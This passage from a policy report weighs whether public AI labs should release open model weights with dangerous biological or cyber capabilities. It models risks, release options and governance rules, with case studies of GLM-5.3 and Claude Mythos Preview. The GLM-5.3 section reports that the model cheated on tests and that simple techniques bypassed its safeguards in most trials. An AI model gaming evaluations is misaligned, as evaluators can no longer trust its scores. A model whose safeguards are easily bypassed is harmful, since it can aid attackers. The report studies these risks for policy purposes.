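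He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, so the yearly cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large. But most of this cost comes from events that would not happen in a typical year, so a lab could publish dangerous models for years without seeing any harm. The industry letter favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is workable for cyberattacks, which happen every day, but in biology the first demonstrated harm could be a pandemic.

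Greenblatt still concluded that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm, because it would reduce the danger that future AI systems might escape human control. He thought open models did this by letting outside researchers study them freely and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expected fatalities at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. On those numbers, a year of open release that caused 100,000 deaths would prevent as many if it lowered the later toll by one part in 16,000.

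This conclusion depends almost entirely on how likely takeover is. Someone who expected 0.1% of humanity to die would need a reduction of about one part in 80, which is much harder to believe. Greenblatt also acknowledged that open models might speed up dangerous progress, and that their benefits would shrink if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. He did not campaign for release, and he expected release to become harmful once models could greatly accelerate AI research or help experts develop new biological weapons.

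One reader replied by comparing Greenblatt's estimate with past epidemics, which killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023, or 2.36 million people a year at the 2025 population. Greenblatt's estimate would raise that by about 4%, and the reader did not know whether this was too high or too low. Greenblatt answered that more formal estimates based on expert surveys existed but were not yet public. The comparison makes his estimate seem less extreme but doesn't test it, because there have been too few deliberate biological attacks.

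Greenblatt's estimate also covers the whole effect of having such models openly available. If one is already available, releasing a second, equally capable model would cause only a small part of those deaths, although it would also benefit safety research less.

But small additions can accumulate. If ten releases each raise the risk by 2%, the total is:

1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22

If each release adds 2% to the risk that existed before it, the risk rises by about 22% after ten releases and doubles after 35. Each lab could truthfully say that its own model added only 2%, because every published model becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

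The calculation assumes that each release adds risk. But if ten labs published nearly identical models, most of the extra risk would come from the first. Risk accumulates when each new model is slightly more capable, runs on cheaper hardware or lacks a safeguard that earlier ones had. Better defences may offset some of the increase between releases, though less in biology than in cybersecurity.

A lab could guard against this by also comparing its model with those available on a fixed date and limiting the total increase since then. With a limit of 10%, four successive increases of 2% would be acceptable, but a fifth would exceed the limit. The lab would have to count other developers' releases too, because the danger to the public is the same whichever developer causes the increase. That might leave a careful lab no room to publish anything, which would be frustrating.

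### A model of who gains from release

Commey's welfare model compares how quickly different groups would find a substitute if a lab withheld its weights. Defenders, such as hospitals and volunteers who maintain software, usually have fewer substitutes than well-resourced attackers. Opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to download, have almost none.

Each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate, λ. After t years, the expected gain from an immediate release, compared with withholding, is:

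gain = usefulness × e^(−λt)

The exponential term is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. The table applies Commey's illustrative rates after one year and sets the model's usefulness to 1 for everyone.

| Group | Rate per year | Has a substitute after a year | Gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
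| Opportunistic attackers | About 0 | About 0% | About 1.00 |

Withholding therefore delays defenders more than it delays well-resourced attackers. This is the best formal argument that release helps defenders. But opportunistic attackers gain twice as much from release as defenders do, so release can still be harmful if there are many such attackers or if each can do great damage.

Commey scores each release policy by adding up the benefits of access, then subtracting the harm from misuse and a one-time loss for weights that nobody can recall. Higher scores are better. Under his main assumptions, early access for chosen defenders followed by publication scores −1.07, slightly ahead of immediate release of open weights with removable safeguards, at −1.11. Controlled access scores −1.46, and open weights with few restrictions score −1.96.

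He then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards were best in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18% and open weights with few restrictions in 7%. In the quarter of combinations with the least opportunistic misuse, controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases, compared with 38% in the quarter with the most.

These shares are not probabilities. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, controlled access ranked first in 32% of the cases and open weights with safeguards in 33%. He lists six inputs to the model that nobody has measured, including the number of attackers that only a public release would enable.

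Some of the assumptions are also doubtful. The model assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, but in reality a new Chinese open model becomes available to both on the same day. It also treats each group as having either an adequate substitute or nothing, which ignores the value of a slightly worse one. The user has to supply the cost of a catastrophe, because the model can't estimate it.

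Commey's examples all come from cybersecurity. If a model were only a fifth as useful to defenders in biology, the defenders' gain in the table would fall to 0.10, while amateurs would still gain 1.00. Amateurs also have the fewest substitutes, so the formula that often favours release in cybersecurity would usually favour withholding in biology.

### When another lab is about to publish

Suppose a public lab has a dangerous model, no equal open model exists, and another lab will publish one in six months. If the public lab publishes now, it brings the harm forward by half a year. It also brings forward the benefits that either model would provide:

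net harm of publishing now = (yearly harm − yearly benefit) × years until the other release

The other lab's plans make the decision less important, but they don't make a harmful release beneficial. If a model would do more harm than good each year, releasing it six months before the other lab does still causes net harm. A lab that is confident its rival will publish can wait six months, then release its own model at little extra risk. The expectation that someone else will soon publish is therefore usually a better reason to wait than to go first.

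Waiting may have a fixed cost, however, such as losing a grant that requires publication this year. The table uses an assumed fixed cost of $300 million. For biology, it uses Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths a year and leaves out the long-term benefits he describes. For cyber, it uses an invented figure of $400 million a year in net harm.

| Time until an equal open model | Biology: extra deaths | Biology: better choice | Cyber: net damage | Cyber: better choice |
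|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50,000 | Wait | $200 million | Publish now |
| 1 year | 100,000 | Wait | $400 million | Wait |
| 3 years | 300,000 | Wait | $1.2 billion | Wait |

Waiting is better in biology even if Greenblatt's estimate is a hundred times too high. Publishing six months early would then cause 500 extra deaths. At $1 million each, that is a loss of $500 million, which is still more than $300 million. In cyber, the choice depends on whether the other release happens.

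The public lab will rarely be certain of that. If there is an 80% chance that the other lab publishes in six months and a 20% chance that nobody does for three years, the average wait is one year, twice the most likely wait. In the cyber example, waiting is the better choice once the chance of a three-year gap exceeds 10%.

Chinese export policy makes such a gap possible. On 16 October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with public comments due by 15 November. As drafted, the controls would not end the supply of open models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt and that new open-source exports would get simplified licences. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China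 won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

The supply is less secure than it was, though. According to CNAS, China's commerce ministry discussed restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July, including a possible ban on public release. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argued in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and security. The Straits Times commentary *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly saw the October draft as a signal that Beijing could stop the exports if it wanted to.

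The draft is also stricter about hacking. It would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes further bans on models trained with sensitive national data and on agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. None of the reported entries specifically covers models that could help someone make a pathogen. The supply of new open models that are good at hacking could therefore shrink, while models useful for biology keep appearing. This would weaken a public lab's argument that similar models are already available, which is currently strongest for cyber.

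American controls could have a similar effect by slowing Chinese developers. A new US rule requires an export licence for a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 processors. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) reports that insiders expect Moonshot's interval between leading models could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing power. In the cyber example, that delay alone would make waiting better than publishing.

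Neither government can recall existing models, and the US rule would not prevent new ones of moderate size. Running 750 H100s for a year provides about 6.6 million GPU-hours, roughly three times what OpenAI reported for gpt-oss-120b. American and European companies also publish weights. Even if Chinese exports stopped completely, a public lab could still point to substitutes for a model no better than gpt-oss-120b, though not for the most capable open model in the world.

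### Whether a public lab should reason like a company

Commey argues that a company may withhold too much, because closed models bring in subscriptions, or publish too much, because a popular open model hurts competitors while other people are harmed by misuse. A public lab has less to gain from either. The state that funds it also pays for some of the damage when attackers shut down a public hospital, so the lab has more reason to weigh benefits and harms to society as a whole. It may still give too little weight to harm in other countries.

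A public lab's release also sets an example. If Switzerland or the European Commission supports publishing a model with a certain level of dangerous ability, companies can cite that decision when they publish something similar. Officials who approved the first release would find it awkward to object. A ministry or hospital might also check a model less carefully because a government supported its release.

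If 35 government-backed projects around the world each published a model that raised the risk by 2%, together they would double it, even though every lab could argue that its own contribution was negligible. A company can answer that it can't control what its competitors do. European public labs have less of an excuse, because several get money or computing from the same institutions, which could set a shared limit on the total added risk.

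Greenblatt is sceptical of setting precedents and thinks that campaigns against early open releases would cause damaging political fights for a doubtful benefit. That is a reasonable objection to campaigning against other developers' releases, but a lab can withhold its own model without winning a political fight. Its example may still have little influence abroad, since there is no good evidence that a company in Hangzhou would withhold a model because a Swiss university did. Too much caution can also set a bad example if other governments copy it and withhold harmless models that hospitals and schools could have used.

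Özcan and colleagues propose that openness should depend on demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure. An expected release by another developer does not demonstrate safety. A public lab can reasonably give weight to substitutes that attackers already have, particularly in cyber, where it can download and compare them with its own model. It should give much less weight to a model that another developer has only announced. In biology, it should not treat a rival's announcement as a reason to publish first.

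## Options between full release and no release

A public lab that decides not to publish a model's weights now can still let people use or study the model. Under structured access, approved people work with the model while the weights stay private. In a staged release, the lab gives access to wider groups over time and checks the evidence before each step. The table lists seven options, which a lab can combine.

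| Option | What it protects against | Benefits of openness that survive | Can the lab reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | All misuse, until the delay ends | None in the meantime | Yes |
| Early access for defenders | Attacks on flaws that defenders have not yet repaired | Help for defenders | Yes, if the lab runs the model itself |
| Hosted use through a public service | Removal of safeguards and unnoticed misuse | Everyday use and some fine-tuning | Yes |
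| Access to internals in a secure facility | Copying of the weights | Most research on how the model works | Yes |
| Download for approved users | Misuse by everyone else, until somebody leaks the weights | Nearly all, but only for approved users | No |
| Release of a smaller or filtered model | Misuse of abilities that this model lacks | All, but for a weaker model | No |
| Methods and data without weights | Misuse by people who can't afford to train a model | Checking of the method, and reuse by other labs | No |

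### How each option works and fails

A delay is easy to arrange, but it fails if nothing has changed by the release date. A lab can reduce this risk by announcing which findings it is waiting for, rather than setting a date.

Early access gives defenders, such as companies that maintain operating systems, time to repair flaws before attackers can use the model. The lab can also keep the model and run it for defenders. Z.ai offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers with one of its models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The head start ends when somebody publishes a comparable model. AISI estimated in July that this takes four to seven months for hacking capabilities, so even a leading lab can't count on a much longer head start. Early access is less useful in biology, where defences take longer to prepare.

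A hosted service lets the public use the model while the lab watches for misuse. It can also let a university adapt the model to a language with few speakers. Thinking Machines sells a service that lets customers fine-tune a model with their own data and training procedures while the company keeps the weights. Offering fine-tuning is riskier than offering a plain chatbot because customers can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, though the company can still close their accounts. Users of a hosted service cannot work offline and depend on the host.

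Hosting also costs money every year. The weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up about 800 gigabytes, so one running copy might need 16 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $420,000 a year, and a popular service with 50 copies would cost $21 million a year. A lab whose grant covers only training would need other funding for this, whereas if it published the weights, users would pay to run the model themselves.

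In a secure facility, researchers can examine and alter the weights but not take them away. This allows research that can't be done through a chatbot. Thinking Machines points out that people know how easily refusals can be removed only because researchers could study open weights directly. Özcan and colleagues also suggest sandboxes, where researchers experiment with a model without access to the raw weights. Sandboxes are safer but rule out much of the work on the model's internals. In a secure facility, an insider could still copy the weights. Such a facility also has room for few researchers, and critics of the lab would need the lab's permission to enter.

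A developer can let only approved users download a model's weights. Those users can do nearly everything with the model that the public could do with open weights. Özcan and colleagues base this option on dbGaP and UK Biobank, two databases that give health and genetic data only to researchers who pass checks and meet security standards. But a single leak can make the weights permanently public. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later.

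Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year. The chance of at least one leak is:

P(leak) = 1 − 0.99^(recipients × years)

If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking the model each year, the chance of at least one leak among 20 recipients is 18% after one year and 63% after five. With 200 recipients, it is 87% after one year. A lab can mark each copy to trace leaks, which might make recipients more careful.

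A lab can publish a smaller model and keep the larger one private. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported that Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash before those of the full GLM-5.3. But a smaller model isn't necessarily safe. Flash has 320 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the largest Apertus, and because a smaller model is cheaper to run, attackers with less money can use it. The smaller model therefore needs its own worst-case test, as does a model trained on filtered data.

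If only the methods and data are published, anyone who wants the model must pay to train it. Training a dense 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take roughly 25 million GPU-hours, or $75 million at $3 per GPU-hour. That cost would stop amateurs but not states or large companies.

Reproducing a model from its published recipe could cost much less if the dangerous ability came from the last part of training. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to later training. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so anyone with Z.ai's full recipe could have started from them. Before publishing a recipe, a lab should check whether someone could use it to make an existing open model dangerous.

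### Three schemes for choosing an option

Tse and colleagues, in their framework for Concordia AI and Z.ai, match three risk zones to different kinds of release:

- **Green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even after other people maliciously fine-tune the model. The developer can publish the weights with documentation and should collect reports of problems afterwards.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with extra precautions by the developer and the websites that host models. The developer can use a staged release, give access to approved researchers, or host the model while it considers publishing the weights.
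- **Red:** the model has crossed a red line. The developer suspends the release until it has evaluated the model again. If the weights are already public, only wider measures such as better defences remain.

The green zone is demanding because it covers modified versions of a model. But Tse and colleagues also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models, and ask for only light measures if it is well behind. This is a poor rule for public labs because their models could approach a biological threshold while still well behind the best closed models.

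The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* proposes tiers of release. Models below set levels of risk would face few restrictions, and more advanced ones would need progressively stronger evidence of safety. Approved researchers could still get access to a model above the safety threshold if it had clear scientific value. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too capable to release safely under any tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

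Thinking Machines asks whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. Its rule is to "choose the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. Access might begin with a limited group on the company's servers, widen to monitored public use and eventually reach open weights. The company doesn't treat these stages as a fixed sequence, and it admits it hasn't settled what evidence should justify or block the next stage.

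The schemes differ most when the evidence is inconclusive. The Centre for Future Generations would keep the weights restricted until someone showed that release was safe. Thinking Machines might do the same, but its rule doesn't require this until the company decides how much evidence is enough.

Tse and colleagues and the Centre for Future Generations both include approved downloads as an option, while Thinking Machines lists hosted fine-tuning and controlled research access instead. Thinking Machines' choice seems better for biological dangers, where a single leak could do lasting harm. None of the three schemes gives a numerical threshold, so a public lab would have to set its own.

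### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, Axios reported. The company had trained the model to find software flaws. But the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks grew more than Z.ai intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Selected security partners first tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. Tse and colleagues report that wider access followed, including through Z.ai's API, which lets other software use the model. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August (IT之家, *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026). The licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service, so it does little to stop a small criminal group. Hardware is a somewhat better barrier, since the model needs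 at least 217 gigabytes of memory (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures the ability to find known flaws, compared with 77.2% for GLM-5.2 and 83.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. The gain over GLM-5.2 was larger on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for Fable 5.

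The partners included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the field tests found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. This is good evidence that the model can help defenders. Z.ai had already announced more than 2,400 flaws on the day it introduced the model, so the total is not evidence that the two-week delay was useful.

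Critics objected before the weights came out. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably make cyberattacks considerably worse. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that critics might be overstating the threat, because Kimi K3 had failed the hardest part of ExploitBench. This was weak reassurance, because GLM-5.3 scored much higher than Kimi K3 on that test.

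Later tests supported the critics. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they acknowledged that the model could also help defenders.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with its own restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily explain. These rates, 12% and 14%, are much lower than Z.ai's 54.4% because Z.ai's score gives credit for partial progress.

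AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had found for an open model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model cheated in separate tests, so testers need to check how it gets its scores. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code had more than doubled since GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

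All these results came too late to affect the release. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, Anthropic on 29 September, and Irregular and the Japanese institute in late October. By 6 September, Hugging Face had counted about 410,000 downloads, though many were probably automatic or repeated.

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of a well-chosen release channel. Three of them work for Z.ai, so this is partly the company's judgement of its own conduct. The staged release was better than immediate publication because security partners saw the model first. But worst-case tests with harmful fine-tuning are also a necessary step in the framework, and Z.ai's model card reports none. The card also gives no safety result that would explain why the weights were fit to publish on 28 August but not on 14 August. On the public evidence, the staged release was more a delay with a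 fixed end date than a series of checks.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it generally. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, though this figure does not show how many were repaired.

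The project gave defenders a four-to-five-month head start before the weights of GLM-5.3 became public. That is far longer than Z.ai's two weeks, and it fits AISI's estimate of the gap between open and closed models. Anthropic could choose when to widen access to its own model, but not when a competitor would publish a similar one.

A public lab could give early access to partners who maintain widely used software, letting them use the model on the lab's servers. Thinking Machines compares early access to responsible disclosure, the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw privately before making it public. Before widening access, the lab could report how many flaws its partners had repaired. It could also use the model to scan the software of small hospitals and volunteer projects that lack the staff to do so themselves.

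Other parts of Glasswing depend on keeping the weights private. Anthropic can cut off a partner who misuses the model, extend the restricted period if repairs take too long, and add safeguards before it gives more people access. A public lab can do these things only while it hosts the model, and if it promised a release date, attackers would know how long they had to wait.

Giving defenders early access to a model is useful only if the model can do something that attackers' models can't. Apertus is so far behind good open models that an early-access programme would give defenders almost no head start. A lab whose model was better at hacking than any other open model would have a much stronger reason to set one up.

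### A hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model

Suppose a public lab has promised to publish a model with 400 billion parameters. It tests the model on 200 private tasks that stand in for the practical work of growing a pathogen, and will release the model openly only if the score is below 50%. In this invented example, the model scores 22% as trained and 46% after the lab's best attempt at harmful fine-tuning.

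The model scores below the threshold both times, but the second result is uncertain. With 200 tasks, its 95% confidence interval is about 39% to 53%. Under Tse and colleagues' framework, the model belongs in the yellow zone, because the lab can't yet call the risk from modified versions broadly acceptable.

The lab should delay the release and improve the test. Using 800 tasks would narrow the interval to about 42.5% to 49.5%, just below the threshold. But more tasks reduce only sampling error, and a real attacker might be better at fine-tuning than the lab. The lab can check for this by comparing scores at different training budgets. Suppose the score was 38% with $100,000, 42% with $300,000 and 46% with $1 million. If the trend continued, an attacker with about $3 million would reach 50%, so the lab should try that budget before it publishes the weights.

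Meanwhile, other findings could justify more limited steps.

| Finding | Step it would justify |
|---|---|
| Skilled outside testers can't get the hosted version above 30%, even with jailbreaks | Monitored public use, without fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning on language data that the lab has inspected doesn't raise the biology score | Hosted fine-tuning for languages |
| Security specialists try to copy the weights out of the facility and fail | Access to internals for approved researchers |
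| DNA suppliers or health agencies identify a defence that the model would help them to build or test | Early access for those organisations |
| A 70-billion-parameter version with filtered training data scores below 25% in its own worst-case test, and more fine-tuning barely helps | Publication of that version |
| The lab's methods and data don't make the best existing open model more dangerous | Publication of the methods and data |
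| The full model's worst-case score levels off well below 50% | Publication of its weights |

If the $3 million test reached 50%, the lab should withhold the weights and reconsider whether its safeguards were strong enough for hosted use. It could still publish the smaller version, which would serve many of the schools and small language communities the project was meant to help.

Approved downloads are hard to justify in this case. With 20 recipients, the chance of a leak within five years is 63%, so approved downloads would be little more than a slow public release. Such downloads would make more sense for a model whose dangerous abilities would soon be obsolete, which is more likely in cyber than in biology.

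The lab might also find that the best existing open model scores 46% after the same fine-tuning. This would strengthen the case for publication, but the lab would also need to compare the two models at the $3 million budget, since models that score equally after cheap training may not do so after more expensive training.

Good results from the hosted service would not be enough to justify publishing the weights. A year without serious misuse might show that the lab's filters and monitoring worked, but neither would protect the published copies. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever the method of release changes.

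## Who decides in a public or intergovernmental lab

A public lab that finds its model dangerous may still have a legal duty to publish the weights, and it may be unclear who in the organisation can decide to withhold them. Governments settle these points, or leave them open, when they write the lab's treaty, grant agreement, prize rules or statutes.

### Whether a dangerous result excuses a lab from publishing

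CERN, the physics laboratory, has one of the strictest duties of openness in European science. Its founders signed a Convention in 1953 under which, as CERN recalls, its results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". The Convention contains no exception for dangerous results. Instead, the founders addressed danger by keeping CERN out of work for military requirements, in the same article.

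The CERN Convention binds only CERN, but the founders of a "CERN for AI" might copy its wording. CERN has to publish its measurements but doesn't have to give everyone a particle accelerator. A lab under a similar treaty could argue that weights are also an instrument and not a result, so it could publish a paper about the model and keep the weights. CERN's practice gives this some support, because it releases data from its largest accelerator at different times and levels of detail, often only after about five years. The opposing argument is that weights are a result because a training run produces them. Tests that found dangerous capabilities would therefore not clearly excuse the lab from releasing the weights. Members could not easily add an exception later if the treaty also copied CERN's amendment rule, which requires every member state to accept a change.

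In its blueprint, CFG recommends a Joint Undertaking instead, an EU body for research partnerships between governments and companies. EU governments can change the rules of such a body by qualified majority, so a single state could not block a safety exception. A Joint Undertaking is also quicker to set up. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it.

EU research grants are more flexible than the CERN Convention. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, requires researchers to make their data "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". The regulation allows exceptions for reasons such as security rules, confidentiality and the EU's competitive interests, and researchers have to justify them in a data management plan. A lab could probably use these exceptions to withhold model weights, if weights count as research data. Its case would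 be stronger if it could cite a written security rule rather than just an alarming test score. OpenEuroLLM's grant comes from another programme, Digital Europe, so whether it could withhold weights would depend on its own grant agreement.

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which EUROPA won, leaves the developer less discretion over release. Cineca, an Italian supercomputing centre, lists "open weights and architecture" among the requirements, along with full compliance with the AI Act. If publishing the weights would break the Act, the winner has a good reason to withhold them, since it can't meet both requirements. But the challenge also asks for modular designs such as mixture-of-experts, which could keep the model below the compute threshold for the Act's systemic-risk duties. EUROPA's developers might then be contractually required to publish, with nothing in the Act to override that requirement.

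Unless the contract covers dangerous capabilities, the developers would have to ask the European Commission to waive the open-release requirement. The Commission would almost certainly agree if the model could guide a novice through making a weapon. Its decision would be harder to predict if the test results were ambiguous, because it has told public authorities, scientists and businesses to expect open models from the competition.

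An earlier EU prize, the Large AI Grand Challenge, avoided the problem, perhaps by accident, because a winner with a dangerous model could have kept the weights and published a paper instead. Winners had to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters and then either release it under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*.

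Apertus's openness seems to depend mainly on its developers' own commitment, and they have already made a rule that a likely and serious danger can stop a release. EFAI's founders have promised a laboratory "based on open science", in the words of the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). That promise is too vague to force anyone to publish weights, but supporters of openness could still use it to press the founders politically.

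### Who could make the decision

Even if the lab is free to withhold its model, someone has to decide whether it should. The table compares five possible decision-makers. The ratings are judgements about typical cases.

| Decider | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Accountability | Resistance to pressure for results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists who built the model | High on the model, often low on weapons | Low | Days | Low | Low |
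| Director | Moderate, with good advisers | Low | Days | High, if the board can dismiss them | Low |
| Council of member states | Low | High from the lab, low from national interests | Months | High | Moderate |
| Independent safety board | High, if it includes weapons and security specialists | High, if the lab doesn't choose its members | Weeks | Low | High |
| National security authority | High on threats | High from the lab, but it may want the model for itself | Weeks | Low, because it works in secret | High |

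The scientists know best how hard they tried to make the model dangerous in testing, but they have also spent years on it and want people to use it. A director has an even stronger conflict of interest, because the next grant may depend on a successful launch. Long-term funding would reduce this pressure, and CFG notes that CERN's members originally committed for at least seven years. EFAI's private partners have committed money for five years, so a difficult test result in the fourth year would arrive just as the director was asking for more.

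Ministers can answer to voters for the decision, but few of them could judge the results of a virology test. A security service could, and it may know which groups are trying to get such a model. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the service may also want it for its own operations, which would give it a reason to recommend secrecy that has little to do with public safety. An intergovernmental lab would have to choose between several such services, or let each of them object.

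Publishing a model a month late rarely does much harm, but somebody must be able to stop a release at once if a tester finds a problem the night before. Several people, including the director and the head of security, could therefore have the power to pause a release, and a body that decides more slowly could have the power to publish.

CFG would give the final say to a board with one representative from each member state, which would approve major decisions about scaling up and distributing models. An independent Scaling and Deployment Board of experts would advise the main board and audit the lab's compliance with its safety framework. The director could not give these experts orders. A second expert body, the Mission Alignment Board, would check whether the lab was keeping to its purpose and publish parts of its audits. CFG wants politicians on the main board because it expects them to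 exert influence anyway and prefers that they do it openly.

This is a sensible division of work, but the experts' advice would not bind the politicians, so the states could publish a model that every expert considered too dangerous. The blueprint also keeps the board out of day-to-day decisions, so somebody has to decide which releases are significant enough to go to the board. If the director decides, they could describe a risky release as routine when under pressure. A capability threshold would be a better trigger, because the board would then have to consider any model that reached the threshold.

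In a later article on the Frontier AI Initiative, the plan that probably became EFAI, CFG recommended a board with both technical and political members. It also wanted the project to move away from deciding by consensus, which it blamed for the troubles of earlier European ventures. A mixed board would understand test results better, but it would make it harder to separate judging the evidence from deciding how much risk to accept.

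EFAI's founders do not appear to have published voting rules. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) reports that EFAI has an advisory committee that includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS. The Élysée named the technology arm of the retailer Schwarz and the chipmaker AMD among the founding private partners. It also announced that the participating states would set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that lets EU countries run a joint digital project.

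EU law already fixes some of an EDIC's governance. An assembly of members takes the main decisions and appoints a director. Companies can join, but the member states together must hold most of the votes, so AMD could not outvote the governments. The Commission has no ordinary vote, though it can veto decisions that concern only activities funded by EU programmes it manages centrally. The assembly must publish its decisions within 15 days. The founders still have to write the voting rules into the statutes and say whether the assembly controls the laboratory's releases or only its supercomputers, since the consortium and the non-profit laboratory may be separate bodies.

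### How voting rules change the outcome

The voting rule matters as much as who votes, because it determines what happens when voters disagree. One state can block a release if releasing a model requires unanimity, or force a release if withholding it does.

Suppose a council has seven members, as many as the states that founded EFAI, and each member independently has the same probability of favouring release. The table shows the chance that the council publishes the model.

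| Rule | Each state 20% likely to favour release | 50% likely | 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release needs all 7 votes | Under 0.01% | 0.8% | 21% |
| Release needs 5 votes | 0.5% | 23% | 85% |
| Simple majority (4 votes) | 3% | 50% | 97% |
| Withholding needs 5 votes | 15% | 77% | 99.5% |
| Withholding needs all 7 votes | 79% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

In the first column, most states would usually oppose release, yet the council publishes the model 79% of the time if withholding it requires unanimity. Real governments discuss the evidence and influence one another, so their votes would not be independent, and the differences would be smaller but still large.

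A council could easily, without intending to, end up with a rule that lets one state force a dangerous release. If the statutes require open weights and can be changed only by unanimous vote, withholding a model also requires a unanimous vote. A treaty modelled on the CERN Convention would have this effect unless it included an exception, even though CERN's council takes most ordinary decisions by simple majority.

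CFG proposes to weight votes partly by each country's investment and to require a weighted supermajority for major decisions. Under a two-thirds rule, states holding more than a third of the votes could block a decision, and two large contributors could probably do so together. Whether this makes the public safer depends on what the council is voting on. The two states could stop a motion to publish, but they could also force publication by blocking a motion to withhold. The blueprint doesn't specify which kind of motion the council would vote on. It also suggests giving the Commission a tie-breaking vote, which would matter only in decisions by simple majority, because a tie already fails under a two-thirds rule.

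Because a release is permanent, repeated votes favour its supporters, who have to win only once. If each of seven states is 50% likely to favour release and five votes are needed, a single vote leads to publication 23% of the time. After three independent votes in successive years, the chance is 54%. A council could prevent this by allowing a new vote only when there is new evidence, such as another test or a new defence.

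Requiring a supermajority to publish a model above the threshold seems the best of these rules. Unanimity would prevent more mistakes, but it would also let one government block a harmless model to protect a domestic company or win a concession in an unrelated negotiation. The lab should be able to publish models below the threshold without a vote, because otherwise governments would end up negotiating over every release.

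### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

In 2011, two research groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health funded both. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people.

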